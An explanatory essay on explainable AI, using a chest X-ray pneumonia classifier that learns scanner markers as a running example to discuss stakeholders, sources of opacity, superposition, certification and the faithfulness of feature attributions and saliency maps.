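# Explanation as a two-way check on the trustworthiness of machine learning systems

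## Who needs to check a machine learning system, and what can an explanation offer them?

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a computer works out how to do a task from examples. In conventional programming, a person writes the rules step by step, and a colleague who doubts the program can read them. The Royal Society's *Explainable AI* (2019), a policy briefing from the UK's academy of sciences, draws this contrast between hardcoded rules and learning from data. The people who build a learned system supply a large set of examples, a mathematical model with many adjustable numbers (its parameters) and a measure of error. During training, the computer repeatedly runs a batch of examples through the model, compares the outputs with the correct answers, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After training, the builders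 estimate how well the model works by running it on examples they held back. The result of training is a list of numbers, often millions of them, with no written rules.

Anyone who wants to rely on such a system needs another way to check it. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to provide one by producing understandable accounts of how a model works or why it gave a particular output. These accounts may be false or, even if true, unhelpful. It is also unclear how far the check can work in the other direction, by letting people who find fault with a system get it changed.

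### A chest X-ray classifier

Suppose a company trains a model to flag pneumonia in chest X-rays. A contractor connects it to a hospital's image archive, the hospital runs it on every new X-ray, and radiologists see its score beside the image. The training images came from hospitals that used portable scanners for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, and those scanners print a line of text in the corner of the image. Because very ill patients have pneumonia more often than others, a model can lower its error by responding to the text, and nothing in the training process favours using signs of disease in the lungs instead.

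The company is invented, but researchers have documented this kind of defect. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained classifiers on radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested them on images from a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH ones (1.2%). They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The model trained on both sources scored 0.931 on new images from those sources and 0.815 in Indiana. A mock model that ignored the images and ranked patients only by hospital scored 0.861.

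To test whether the imbalance between hospitals was responsible, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both hospitals, the model scored about the same on familiar images (0.739) and Indiana images (0.732). When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on familiar images but 0.641 on Indiana images. The shortcut therefore made the model look better in the developers' own test without helping patients elsewhere.

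Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. Heat maps of that network highlighted a metal token that technicians place on the patient, but the study did not show that the pneumonia classifier itself used the token. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, came closer to showing that a disease classifier uses such markers. When they swapped the left and right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image, the predicted odds of disease moved with the marker, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

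### The parties and their questions

The company in the example is the developer, which designs and trains the model. Its engineers need to know whether the model works for the reason they intended and, if it doesn't, which data or design decision to change.

The integrator, like a contractor, builds the model into a product or service and installs it. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) divides stakeholders into users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators, with no separate place for integrators. This is a gap, because an integrator can spoil a sound model. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues found that the emergency department's scanners stored images with black and white reversed, but only when they went through the images by hand. An integrator needs to know which properties of the input the model depends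 on, because a routine file conversion may alter one of them without anybody noticing.

The hospital is the operator, the organisation that runs the system in its own work (a "deployer" in EU law). It must find out whether the developer's results hold for its own patients and equipment, whether they continue to hold, and whether its use of the system is lawful. Langer and colleagues add that operators want their staff to accept the system, an aim that can conflict with checking it.

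Radiologists are the users, the people who act on the output. They work on one image at a time and need to know whether to follow the score for that image. Patients are the affected people. The system helps to make decisions about them, and they often don't know that a model was involved. Langer and colleagues list fairness as a central concern of affected people. *Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017) describes a more specific need, to understand why the system reached one particular decision, such as a refused loan or a criminal sentence, well enough to challenge it. Regulators set the rules for everyone else involved, and after an accident they need a record detailed enough to establish who was responsible.

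### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust here means that people rely on a system, and trustworthiness means that the system deserves that reliance for a given task. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) describes trust as a characteristic of the user and trustworthiness as a characteristic of the system in relation to a task.

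A claim that a system is trustworthy should specify the task, though this is easy to leave out. In *Contextual Trust*, an undergraduate philosophy thesis, Kearns (2022) describes lending a car to a friend who had earned his licence in a quiet suburb, and who then drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco. The friend was a trustworthy driver in the suburb but not in the city. A classifier moved from Mount Sinai to Indiana is in much the same position, except that perhaps nobody in Indiana knows what data it was trained on.

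The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Langer and colleagues describe two ways users can fail at this. Users who trust the system too little supervise it constantly and lose any benefit it had, while users who trust it too much accept outputs they should have challenged. An explanation that simply raises trust will help users who trust too little but harm those who already trust too much.

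It is also easy to raise people's trust. Weller describes an experiment, published in 1978 by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which researchers asked to jump the queue at a library photocopier. 60% of people let them in when they gave no reason, 94% when they gave a real one (being in a rush), and 93% when they gave an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). Weller worries that an operator could soothe users with explanations that are just as empty. He suggests asking who an explanation's audience is and who benefits from it, and being suspicious when these are different people.

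### Kinds of explanation

Transparency is how open a system's workings and development are to the people who need to check it. Its opposite, opacity, always depends on the person, since a system is opaque to anyone who cannot learn or understand its workings. An explanation is narrower than transparency. It answers a particular question for a particular audience and necessarily leaves things out. The vendor could provide one without the other. It could publish all of its model's parameters (the network that Zech and colleagues used had 6,963,081) without helping the radiologists understand the model, or supply a neat picture with every result while keeping the training data secret.

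A local explanation accounts for one output, such as the score for a patient's radiograph, while a global explanation accounts for how the model behaves in general. The Royal Society suggests that local explanations are often best for users, and that developers may need global ones to understand when a model will perform well or badly.

Explanations also differ in where they come from. An inherently interpretable model is simple enough that a person can read directly how it reaches its output; a short list of if-then rules is the usual example. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied, after training, to a model that people cannot read. Both distinctions apply at once, as the X-ray case shows.

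| | Read off an interpretable model | Produced post hoc |
|---|---|---|
| One output | The points that this patient's age, temperature and scan findings add to a risk score | A heat map of the regions that most affected the score on this radiograph |
| The whole model | The complete scoring sheet | A small decision tree that approximately imitates the classifier |

Another post hoc form, the counterfactual explanation, states what would have to change in the input for the output to change. Some systems are only partly readable. The Royal Society describes one that the AI company DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital built from more than 14,000 retinal scans. One neural network turns the scan into a map of features such as haemorrhages, and a second derives a diagnosis from the map. Clinicians can inspect this map, though neither network is readable.

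Post hoc methods raise a new concern about faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. Weller points out that comparing an explanation with what a human thinks is relevant in the image doesn't test faithfulness. A heat map that highlights the lung will satisfy a radiologist, but it is a bad explanation if the classifier was using the corner of the image.

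### Two senses of "two-way"

Even a faithful explanation can only help people know something about a system. Langer and colleagues distinguish between whether a system is fair or safe and whether a person can tell if it is. Explanations mostly help people tell. If the heat map shows that the classifier depends on the scanner's text, the classifier will keep depending on it until someone intervenes.

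A two-way explanation is an exchange in which each side gives reasons, can dispute the other's, and can change as a result. The Royal Society observes that explaining is often a social interaction in which two actors exchange information. It also lists being contestable among the properties people want AI systems to have, meaning that users have the information they need to argue against a decision.

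The exchange can take place between a person and a system. The classifier shows a heat map with its output, the radiologist marks the corner as irrelevant, and the model stops using it. The exchange can also take place between the parties. The vendor tells the hospital, through the contractor, what data it trained the model on and where the model is weak. The hospital reports that scores jumped when it bought new portable scanners, and the vendor has to respond and perhaps retrain the model. Either exchange can happen without the other. A radiologist may correct the system every day without the vendor hearing of it, and a vendor may keep excellent fault records for a product that gives its users no way to object.

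### Is testing enough?

Some people think most of this is unnecessary because a medical tool should be judged by whether patients do better with it, which careful trials measure directly. The bioethicist Alex John London, who has made the best-known case for this view, argues that doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, that trial results are often more reliable than the theories offered to explain them, and that choosing a readable model over a more accurate one can harm or kill patients. Weller similarly says that if self-driving cars pass strict safety tests and accidents are extremely rare, it may make sense to use them without full transparency.

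In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 papers on whether clinical AI needs to be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. The Royal Society reports that citizens' juries in 2018 weighed accuracy against explanation for uses such as diagnosing strokes and shortlisting job applicants. Jurors put accuracy first in some cases and explanation in others, and they cared more about explanation where someone would need it to challenge a decision or change their own behaviour.

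In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explanation but still treat thorough evaluation as the default. They argue that we don't have to choose between the two.

The comparison with drugs is also weaker than it looks. Blackman and Veerapen quote the objection that a drug's measured effect usually carries over from the trial to the clinic, while a model's accuracy may not hold at another hospital in the same city. Poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand, for instance, left an eye-disease model unable to grade many images. Blackman and Veerapen answer that a clinician can foresee such failures by looking at how the developer built and tested the model, without explanations of individual outputs. That seems right, but it requires the vendor to open its data and methods to the hospital, which is already half of the exchange between the parties.

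Testing at more sites would catch many weaknesses, as the Indiana images did for the pneumonia model, but it can miss shortcuts that work at every site. DeGrave and colleagues found that their COVID-19 models lost half of their predictive performance on a second dataset. Some of the remaining performance could still have come from shortcuts, because patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in both datasets. Zech and colleagues give a starker example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a model could learn to identify collapsed lungs by detecting the tubes. It might score well at every hospital that tested it but miss the condition in newly arrived emergency patients who have not yet been treated.

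A trial on untreated patients would reveal this, but somebody would first have to think of running it. In the COVID-19 study, heat maps drew attention to the markers and the swapping experiment then confirmed their effect, so the explanation and the test each did something the other could not.

A test score also leaves out much of what most of the parties need to know. The vendor learns that accuracy fell in Indiana but not what to repair, and the contractor cannot work out which image conversions are harmless. The hospital knows only how the system performed on last year's scanners. Zech and colleagues simulated a screening programme with the threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, and in Indiana only about 13 of every thousand flagged radiographs were true cases. That rate does not show the radiologist whether the image in front of her is one of them. A patient cannot use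 an average to contest a missed diagnosis, and a regulator cannot use it to apportion blame between vendor, contractor and hospital.

We can be much less certain that explanations fill these gaps than that the gaps exist. Cinà and colleagues report that Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, find explanations useful for understanding a model in general but not for judging a single case, which is where the radiologist wants help. Langer and colleagues collected more than 100 publications that recommend explanation as a way to meet various parties' needs, and most offered no empirical evidence that it does.

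## Why is it hard to read or trace what a trained system does?

Suppose the radiologists in the X-ray example ask why the classifier keeps flagging healthy patients, and nobody gives them an answer. Much of the later discussion of such opacity starts from a 2016 article in which the sociologist Jenna Burrell separated three causes. A company may deliberately conceal its model or its data, often to protect a trade secret. People who could look at the code may lack the technical skill to understand it. Or there may be nobody who knows the answer, because even an expert with full access faces what Burrell describes as a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and the way people reason. Training adjusts millions of numbers together to reduce an error, while people explain things with a handful of concepts they can name.

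A court can order a company to open its files, and a hospital can train its staff in statistics, but neither step addresses the mismatch. Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023) therefore suggest in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* that the best way to make a system transparent depends on the source of its opacity.

### What an expert with full access might still not know

The philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets secrecy and lack of skill aside and asks what can remain opaque to the skilled people who build and use a system. She distinguishes three things they might know:

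- Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm the program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that turn an input into an output.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one particular occasion, with particular hardware and data.

Hand-written software can fail on all three counts. Programmers patch climate models over the years with fixes that work for no principled reason, until nobody can say exactly what algorithm the whole model follows. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey compared the results of running the same model in two standard software packages and found coding errors that their field had not known about. Cosmic rays flip bits in the detectors of balloon-borne telescopes, and reading the code would not reveal these errors.

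Someone can ask about a system's function (whether the classifier uses the scanner's printed text), its structure (which parts of the network respond to that text) or a particular run (whether this morning's image reached the model with black and white reversed, as at Mount Sinai). Creel argues that knowing one of these doesn't guarantee knowing another, which matters when a developer publishes its source code and calls the system transparent. A machine learning system involves at least two algorithms, the one that does the learning and the one that learning produces. Engineers wrote the first and understand it well, but an outsider may learn very little about the second from the published code.

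Creel argues that speed has little to do with why computations are hard to understand. She is replying to the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who suggested that a computation would become transparent if someone could slow it down enough for a person to examine each step. Creel points out that even simple sums happen too fast to watch, and people check them afterwards. Checking a long enough computation could take more than a lifetime, and a person who finished might still not understand how the steps together produced the result. Similarly, she says, someone with a neural network's weights and an image could work out every unit's response and predict the classification without learning why the network got it right or how much each unit contributed.

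### Behaviour that lies in the weights

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, often called neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes on the total. In many networks, a unit replaces a negative total with zero before passing it on. Everything the network has learned is in the weights and constants, not in the code, which could be the same for a network that detects pneumonia and one that identifies dog breeds.

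Someone who read out the parameters of Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network at one per second, without stopping, would need more than 80 days, and would have no rule at the end of it, because a single weight means nothing by itself. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, contrast this with a generalised additive model, which has the form

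y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

If x₁ is a patient's age, f₁ shows what age contributes to the result y, whatever the other inputs are. In a neural network, what one pixel contributes depends on the other pixels. A 224 by 224 image contains more than 1.2 billion pixel pairs, and a network can also respond to much larger combinations. Seet and colleagues attribute the poor readability of deep networks to these interactions, which are hard to separate.

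A trained network would be easier to read if each unit stood for one recognisable thing. An engineer could then find the "portable scanner" unit and see when it was active. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study from Harvard and the AI company Anthropic, reports such units in image networks, but they seem rare in large language models, where a unit often responds to several unrelated things. The study explores superposition as an explanation. A network in superposition stores more features (properties of the input that it has learned to detect) than it has units. It does this by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across several units and letting the patterns overlap.

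Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give a small example with three colours and two units. If one unit stood for red and the other for blue, the network would have no way to represent green. It can instead give each colour a direction, with the three directions spread evenly around a circle:

red = (1, 0), green = (−1/2, √3/2), blue = (−1/2, −√3/2)

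The two numbers are the activities of the two units. The first unit now helps represent all three colours, and green is spread over both units. An engineer who looks only at the first unit and sees −1/2 cannot tell whether the input was green or blue.

A later layer can still recover the colour. For each colour, it multiplies the two activities by the matching numbers in that colour's direction, adds the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. Pure green gives totals of −1/2 for red, 1 for green and −1/2 for blue, so only green remains. Red and green together give 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so both remain at half strength. But all three colours at full strength cancel out to (0, 0), the same result as for black, so white and black cannot be distinguished. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give a subtler example, in which a dark red and a medium salmon both become (1/3, 0). These collisions do not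 occur if no more than two of the three colours are ever present at once.

Superposition depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active at a time. Elhage and colleagues tested this by training tiny networks to compress five invented features into two units and then reconstruct them. They set how often each feature was zero and how much an error on it counted. When all the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When the features were usually zero, it stored extra ones in overlapping directions, which caused some interference. Networks without the step that replaces negative totals with zero never stored extra features this way.

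The researchers could see the overlap because they had invented the features. Nobody has a list of features for a real network, and Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Seet and colleagues are less cautious. They treat superposition as an expected result of training highly connected networks, and say that attempts to locate a concept in one part of a network will typically fail. This seems too strong if it means that nobody can separate the patterns, since Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite work that has broken the activity of language models down into recognisable concepts. Whether such readings are accurate is a question about faithfulness. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also cite evidence that some features have a more complicated shape than a single direction, so the colour example is a simplification even where superposition occurs.

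According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, rare features are the natural candidates for superposition because they seldom interfere with one another. This is a problem for anyone inspecting a medical model, because they are often looking for a rare disease or an odd scanning artefact.

### Many models fit the same data

Many different networks can fit the same data, so even someone who could read a network perfectly would be reading only one of them. Suppose hospital A supplies 1,000 images, 500 from ill patients and 500 from healthy ones. The scanner's text marker appears on 450 of the images from ill patients and 50 of those from healthy ones, so a model that uses only the marker is right 900 times. A model that uses only the lung is also right 900 times, and gets the other 100 wrong because the signs of disease are sometimes faint or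 misleading. Both score 90%, so the vendor cannot tell from the score which one it has.

At hospital B, half the patients are again ill, but the marker is unrelated to illness. If it appears on a fraction q of the images, the marker model correctly labels a fraction q of the ill patients and 1 − q of the healthy ones. Its accuracy is ½q + ½(1 − q), which is 50% for any q. The lung model is still 90% accurate if lungs look the same on hospital B's scanners.

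Models can also combine the two signs. The table assumes that the marker and the lung mislead independently of each other, and that the marker appears on half of hospital B's images.

| The model flags a patient when | Accuracy at hospital A | Accuracy at hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| the marker is present | 90% | 50% |
| the lung looks diseased | 90% | 90% |
| either sign is present | 90% | 70% |
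| both signs are present | 90% | 70% |

Real classifiers are probably more like the mixtures, since even the most lopsided model Zech and colleagues built did better than chance in Indiana.

The choice between these models matters even at hospital A. The marker model and the lung model each misclassify 100 of the 1,000 patients, but only 10 of those patients are the same, so the models disagree about 180. The mixed models harm different patients: the one that flags a patient when either sign is present misses 5 ill patients and raises 95 false alarms, while the one that requires both signs misses 95 and raises 5. A vendor that trained several models and compared their answers image by image would notice these differences, but one that trained a single model would not.

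Many different models can perform equally well on the same task. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Training usually starts from random weights, so a second run on the same data could produce a different model. Some researchers use the effect to argue for choosing a simple model from among the accurate ones. For a system already in use, it means that neither the developer's intention nor a high score is evidence of how the model works.

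### Where the chain from requirement to test breaks

Aircraft engineers can check complicated software without keeping all of it in mind at once. Suppose an autopilot must disconnect when the pilot pushes hard on the controls. Engineers break this requirement into more detailed ones, programmers write code for each, and testers write tests for each piece of code. Every item includes a reference to the items it came from. When something goes wrong, an investigator can follow the references from the behaviour to the code and then to the requirement or decision behind it. Engineers can also spot code that doesn't trace to any requirement and so shouldn't be there.

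Standards such as DO-178C for aircraft and ISO 26262 for cars govern safety practice. Rueß (2022) observes in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* that current practice covers only deterministic systems in well-defined surroundings and usually relies on a human operator as the last resort.

In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues examined what happens when part of a certified system learns from data. Their working group of specialists from Airbus, Renault, Thales, the French railway company SNCF and other organisations considered only a relatively easy case, in which training ends before the system enters service. They concluded that existing standards are not sufficient, because the standards don't cover activities such as collecting and labelling data or training a model.

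The chain already weakens at the requirements. Engineers often turn to machine learning because nobody can specify the task in detail. "Flag pneumonia" is a requirement, but nobody knows how to break it down into conditions on pixels. Delseny and colleagues suggest that the training data and the model's structure and parameters could count as detailed requirements. This formally completes the chain, but it also makes using the marker in hospital A's images as much a requirement as using the lung, and a reviewer could approve every image without noticing.

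Reviewing the code is not enough to establish what a trained system does. Delseny and colleagues compare learned models with Kalman filters, an older technique for estimating an aircraft's position that also depends heavily on measured data. Checking the code isn't enough for those filters either, so certifiers use a special standard with detailed tests, which draws on precise models of satellite errors and gravity. No comparable model exists for how pneumonia looks on a radiograph.

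The working group also tried to start from design decisions, such as the data, the starting weights and the training method, and work out how a bad choice would affect safety. One of their examples is a designer who sets all the starting weights to zero, which is a mistake because units that start out identical tend to stay identical. But tracing such a mistake through training to its effect on safety proved "intractable in practice", and they settled for studying how design choices affect intermediate properties such as robustness. They were specialists with full access to the process, so secrecy and lack of skill cannot explain the failure.

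A tester of ordinary software can divide the possible inputs into groups that the program treats alike and test one input from each. Delseny and colleagues report that it isn't clear how to define such groups for a neural network, and without them any set of tests covers only a tiny part of the possible images.

Engineers can sometimes restore part of the link between requirements and a trained system. With a decision tree, they can read every decision from the root to the final answer and use these as a full set of detailed requirements. With some neural networks, they can prove that a particular requirement holds. Researchers applied a proof method called Reluplex to a network for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions, and verified, for example, that the network gives no strong alert when the other aircraft is far above or below. Such a proof connects a requirement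 to the finished network even if no one understands the weights. However, the method works only for requirements that engineers can write as linear relations between variables, which they can do for distances and speeds but not for "this lung has pneumonia".

Aircraft makers already buy processors so complex that they are partly black boxes. Certifiers accept them largely on their record, which includes years in service, wide use and a falling rate of published errors. Delseny and colleagues doubt that this approach would work for machine learning, because a processor has a strictly specified set of instructions and very many users, while a learned component usually does one specialised task in more varied conditions.

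### Links that people lose or withhold

The breaks described so far would occur even if a company kept perfect records and shared them all. Many systems have further gaps because someone discarded or withheld information.

Provenance is the record of where each training example came from, who labelled it and what anyone has done to it since. A radiograph doesn't record that portable scanners were used for sicker patients. If the company merged files from several hospitals and dropped the column that named the scanner, its own engineers would struggle to discover this. Creel gives a similar example from criminal justice, where courts use risk scores to predict whether a person will offend again. These scores often rely on the person's earlier arrests. Where the police are more likely to arrest people of one race for the same crime, the scores reflect that bias. Nobody can find it by studying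 the algorithm or the code, because it comes from how people collected the data.

A purchased base model creates a bigger gap. This is a large network that one company trains on general data and another adapts with its own examples. The X-ray vendor might document all its radiographs and still know nothing about the data that shaped most of the weights. A base model with many customers could in principle build a service record, as a processor does, but only if its versions stay fixed long enough and the supplier publishes the faults.

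Vendors that run a model on their own servers can also replace it without telling anyone. If the vendor swapped the lung model for the marker model, accuracy at hospital A would stay at 90%, but the answer would change for 180 of every 1,000 patients. Someone who later investigated a missed diagnosis might be examining a different model from the one that missed it. To rule this out, the investigator needs what Creel calls run transparency, which includes knowing which version ran and exactly what image it received.

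### What tools can fix and what needs disclosure

Better tools could help most with the obstacles inside the network. Superposition is a technical problem, and researchers may learn to separate overlapping features reliably. Seet and colleagues would rather avoid superposition by building models whose parts interact less, though they expect such models to be competitive mainly on smaller datasets. Tools can also help distinguish equally accurate models, sometimes without the vendor's cooperation. A hospital that can only submit images and read the scores could paste the marker onto healthy patients' radiographs and see whether the scores rise, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped markers between images. The hospital would first have to suspect the marker, which is much more likely if it knows where the training images came from.

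No tool can reliably work out from the weights who labelled the images, which scanner took them or what data a supplier used to train its base model. The hospital depends on the vendor for this information, the vendor depends on its supplier, and all of them depend on somebody having kept records at the time. A hospital could often detect a silent update itself by submitting the same 200 images every week and comparing the scores, but this would not show what had changed or why.

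Disclosure also cannot supply every missing link, because some never existed. If the radiologists ask why the classifier uses the marker, the vendor could search all its files without finding a requirement, line of code or decision that specified this use. At most, the vendor can show them which images made the marker useful, then change the data and retrain the model.

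## Do explanations describe the system truly?

If no file records why the X-ray classifier uses the scanner's marker, someone has to reconstruct the reason from the trained model. They can apply a post hoc method, which usually varies the input and checks how the output changes, or try to interpret the activity inside the network. If the system is a language model, they can also read its chain of thought, the text it writes before it answers.

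An unfaithful explanation can lead an engineer to repair the wrong thing, though even a faithful one may not help anybody. Faithfulness is hard to check because nobody has the true account to compare an explanation with. Researchers therefore test it indirectly, by damaging a model to see whether the explanation changes, or by planting a cause to see whether the explanation includes it.

### Dividing up a score

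Feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. Suppose the classifier gives a score of 0.1 to a radiograph with neither the marker nor a lung opacity (a cloudy patch that may be pneumonia), 0.6 with only the marker, 0.3 with only the opacity and 0.9 with both. For a patient's image that has both, the marker's contribution depends on the order in which we add them. Adding the marker first raises the score by 0.5, while adding it after the opacity raises the score by 0.6.

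Shapley values, which come from game theory, average over all the orders. The value for feature i, out of n features, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not include i. v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before i. With two features there are two orders, each with a weight of ½:

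marker = ½(0.6 − 0.1) + ½(0.9 − 0.3) = 0.55

opacity = ½(0.3 − 0.1) + ½(0.9 − 0.6) = 0.25

The two values sum to 0.8, the difference between 0.9 and 0.1. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) calls this property completeness.

Exact Shapley values become impractical to compute as the number of features grows. Ten features have 1,024 possible sets, and the pixels of an X-ray have far too many to try, so SHAP, the best-known tool of this kind, samples some of the sets or blocks out groups of pixels. These methods also need a definition of an "absent" feature. SHAP replaces absent features with values from other examples, usually the training data, and a related method, Integrated Gradients, often compares the image with a completely black one, but neither uses an X-ray of the same patient with healthy lungs.

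Other methods do not use Shapley values. A gradient map shows how much a very small change in each pixel would affect the output. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. This formula is a surrogate, a readable model used in place of an unreadable one. A surrogate can also approximate a whole model, as when a small decision tree imitates the classifier.

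A surrogate can produce the same outputs as a model for different reasons, so counting how often their outputs match, an obvious test, can't show that the surrogate describes how the model works. The earlier marker model and lung model agreed on 820 of hospital A's 1,000 images. A surrogate tree that used only the lung would therefore match the marker model 82% of the time while misdescribing how that model worked on every image.

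Counterfactual explanations are easier to check, because anyone with access to the model can make the change and see what happens. If the classifier flags scores above 0.5, erasing the marker from the patient's image lowers the score to 0.3 and removes the flag. Erasing the opacity instead lowers the score only to 0.6, so the flag remains. It is therefore true that the classifier would not have flagged this image without the marker. If the cut-off were 0.7, erasing either sign would remove the flag. An explanation that mentioned only the opacity would then be true and would probably satisfy the radiologist, who would learn nothing about the marker.

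### Heat maps of broken models

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They first replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input. A map that depends on what the network learned should change as more weights are replaced. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. They argue that if someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the explanation stayed the same, it cannot have explained anything about how scans relate to diagnoses.

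Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the output back to the pixels, failed, and so did its variant Guided GradCAM. Their maps hardly changed however much of the network the researchers destroyed. The maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained model. Such a map might trace the ribs and lungs neatly enough to convince a radiologist even if the network had learned nothing.

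Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. Its maps show whether each pixel counts towards or against the output, and with these signs included, their correlation with the original maps fell to zero almost as soon as the researchers randomised the top layers. When they looked only at the size of each pixel's contribution, the shape of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of the network.

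Later work has made these failures look less general. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that they depend on the task and the data. Its experiments used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label, so the researchers knew which object a good map should highlight. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version of the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on how researchers randomise the weights.

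Failing the original test is therefore evidence against a method for the kind of network and image tested, but perhaps not for others. Passing it is weak evidence for the method, because a map that depends on the network's weights can still highlight the wrong pixels.

### Methods that disagree

A cautious hospital could apply several explanation methods and trust the result when they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 routinely used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal according to one method and against it according to another.

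Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. One of their neural networks predicted criminal defendants' risk scores from seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods' rankings of the features were negatively correlated for some defendants. Another network sorted news stories by topic. When the researchers compared each method's 11 most important words, most pairs of methods had fewer than a tenth of them in the same position.

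For photographs, agreement between explanation methods depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely when both scored patches of the image (a rank correlation of 0.90). Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored individual pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

The researchers also showed conflicting explanations to a group of academics and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

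These conflicts do not prove that any of the methods is wrong. In the X-ray example, erasing the marker from the patient's image lowers the score by 0.6, adding it to an image with neither sign raises the score by 0.5, and the marker's Shapley value is 0.55. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. Heat maps seldom come with a note of what they measure, so users can easily think two maps contradict each other when they don't.

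Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove much either, because several methods can agree and all be wrong. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. Users might find such models less confusing, but the extra training changes the models as well as their explanations.

### What an attribution cannot settle

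People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. A loan applicant may want to know whether a better credit score would help, or a hospital whether its classifier responds to a watermark. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for an important class of methods, the attribution alone is not enough to answer such questions.

| | Original classifier | Alternative classifier |
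|---|---|---|
| Score with neither sign | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Score with the marker only | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Score with the opacity only | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Score with both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shapley value of the marker | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Shapley value of the opacity | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The attributions are identical, but the classifiers behave differently. Erasing the opacity from the patient's image lowers the original classifier's score to 0.6, while the alternative's stays at 0.9. If the marker is erased instead, the original no longer flags the patient at a cut-off of 0.5, but the alternative still does.

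The theorem concerns features that vary continuously, such as the brightness of a pixel. It applies to methods that are complete and linear, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients are. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own. The theorem also assumes that at least some of the baseline lies away from the example, and that the models are flexible enough to behave one way near the example and another way further off, as neural networks of a reasonable size are.

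Suppose a user looks at the attribution and has to decide whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. Let the sensitivity be the chance of correctly recognising a rising model, and the specificity the chance of correctly recognising a falling one, each for whichever model is hardest to judge. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin instead of using the attribution would score 0.5 on both, so the attribution cannot guarantee anything better. The proof holds the model's behaviour fixed for inputs close to the patient's and changes it for more distant inputs until the attribution takes any chosen value. This works because a complete attribution must add up to the difference from the baseline, so it depends on how the model behaves far from the patient's input.

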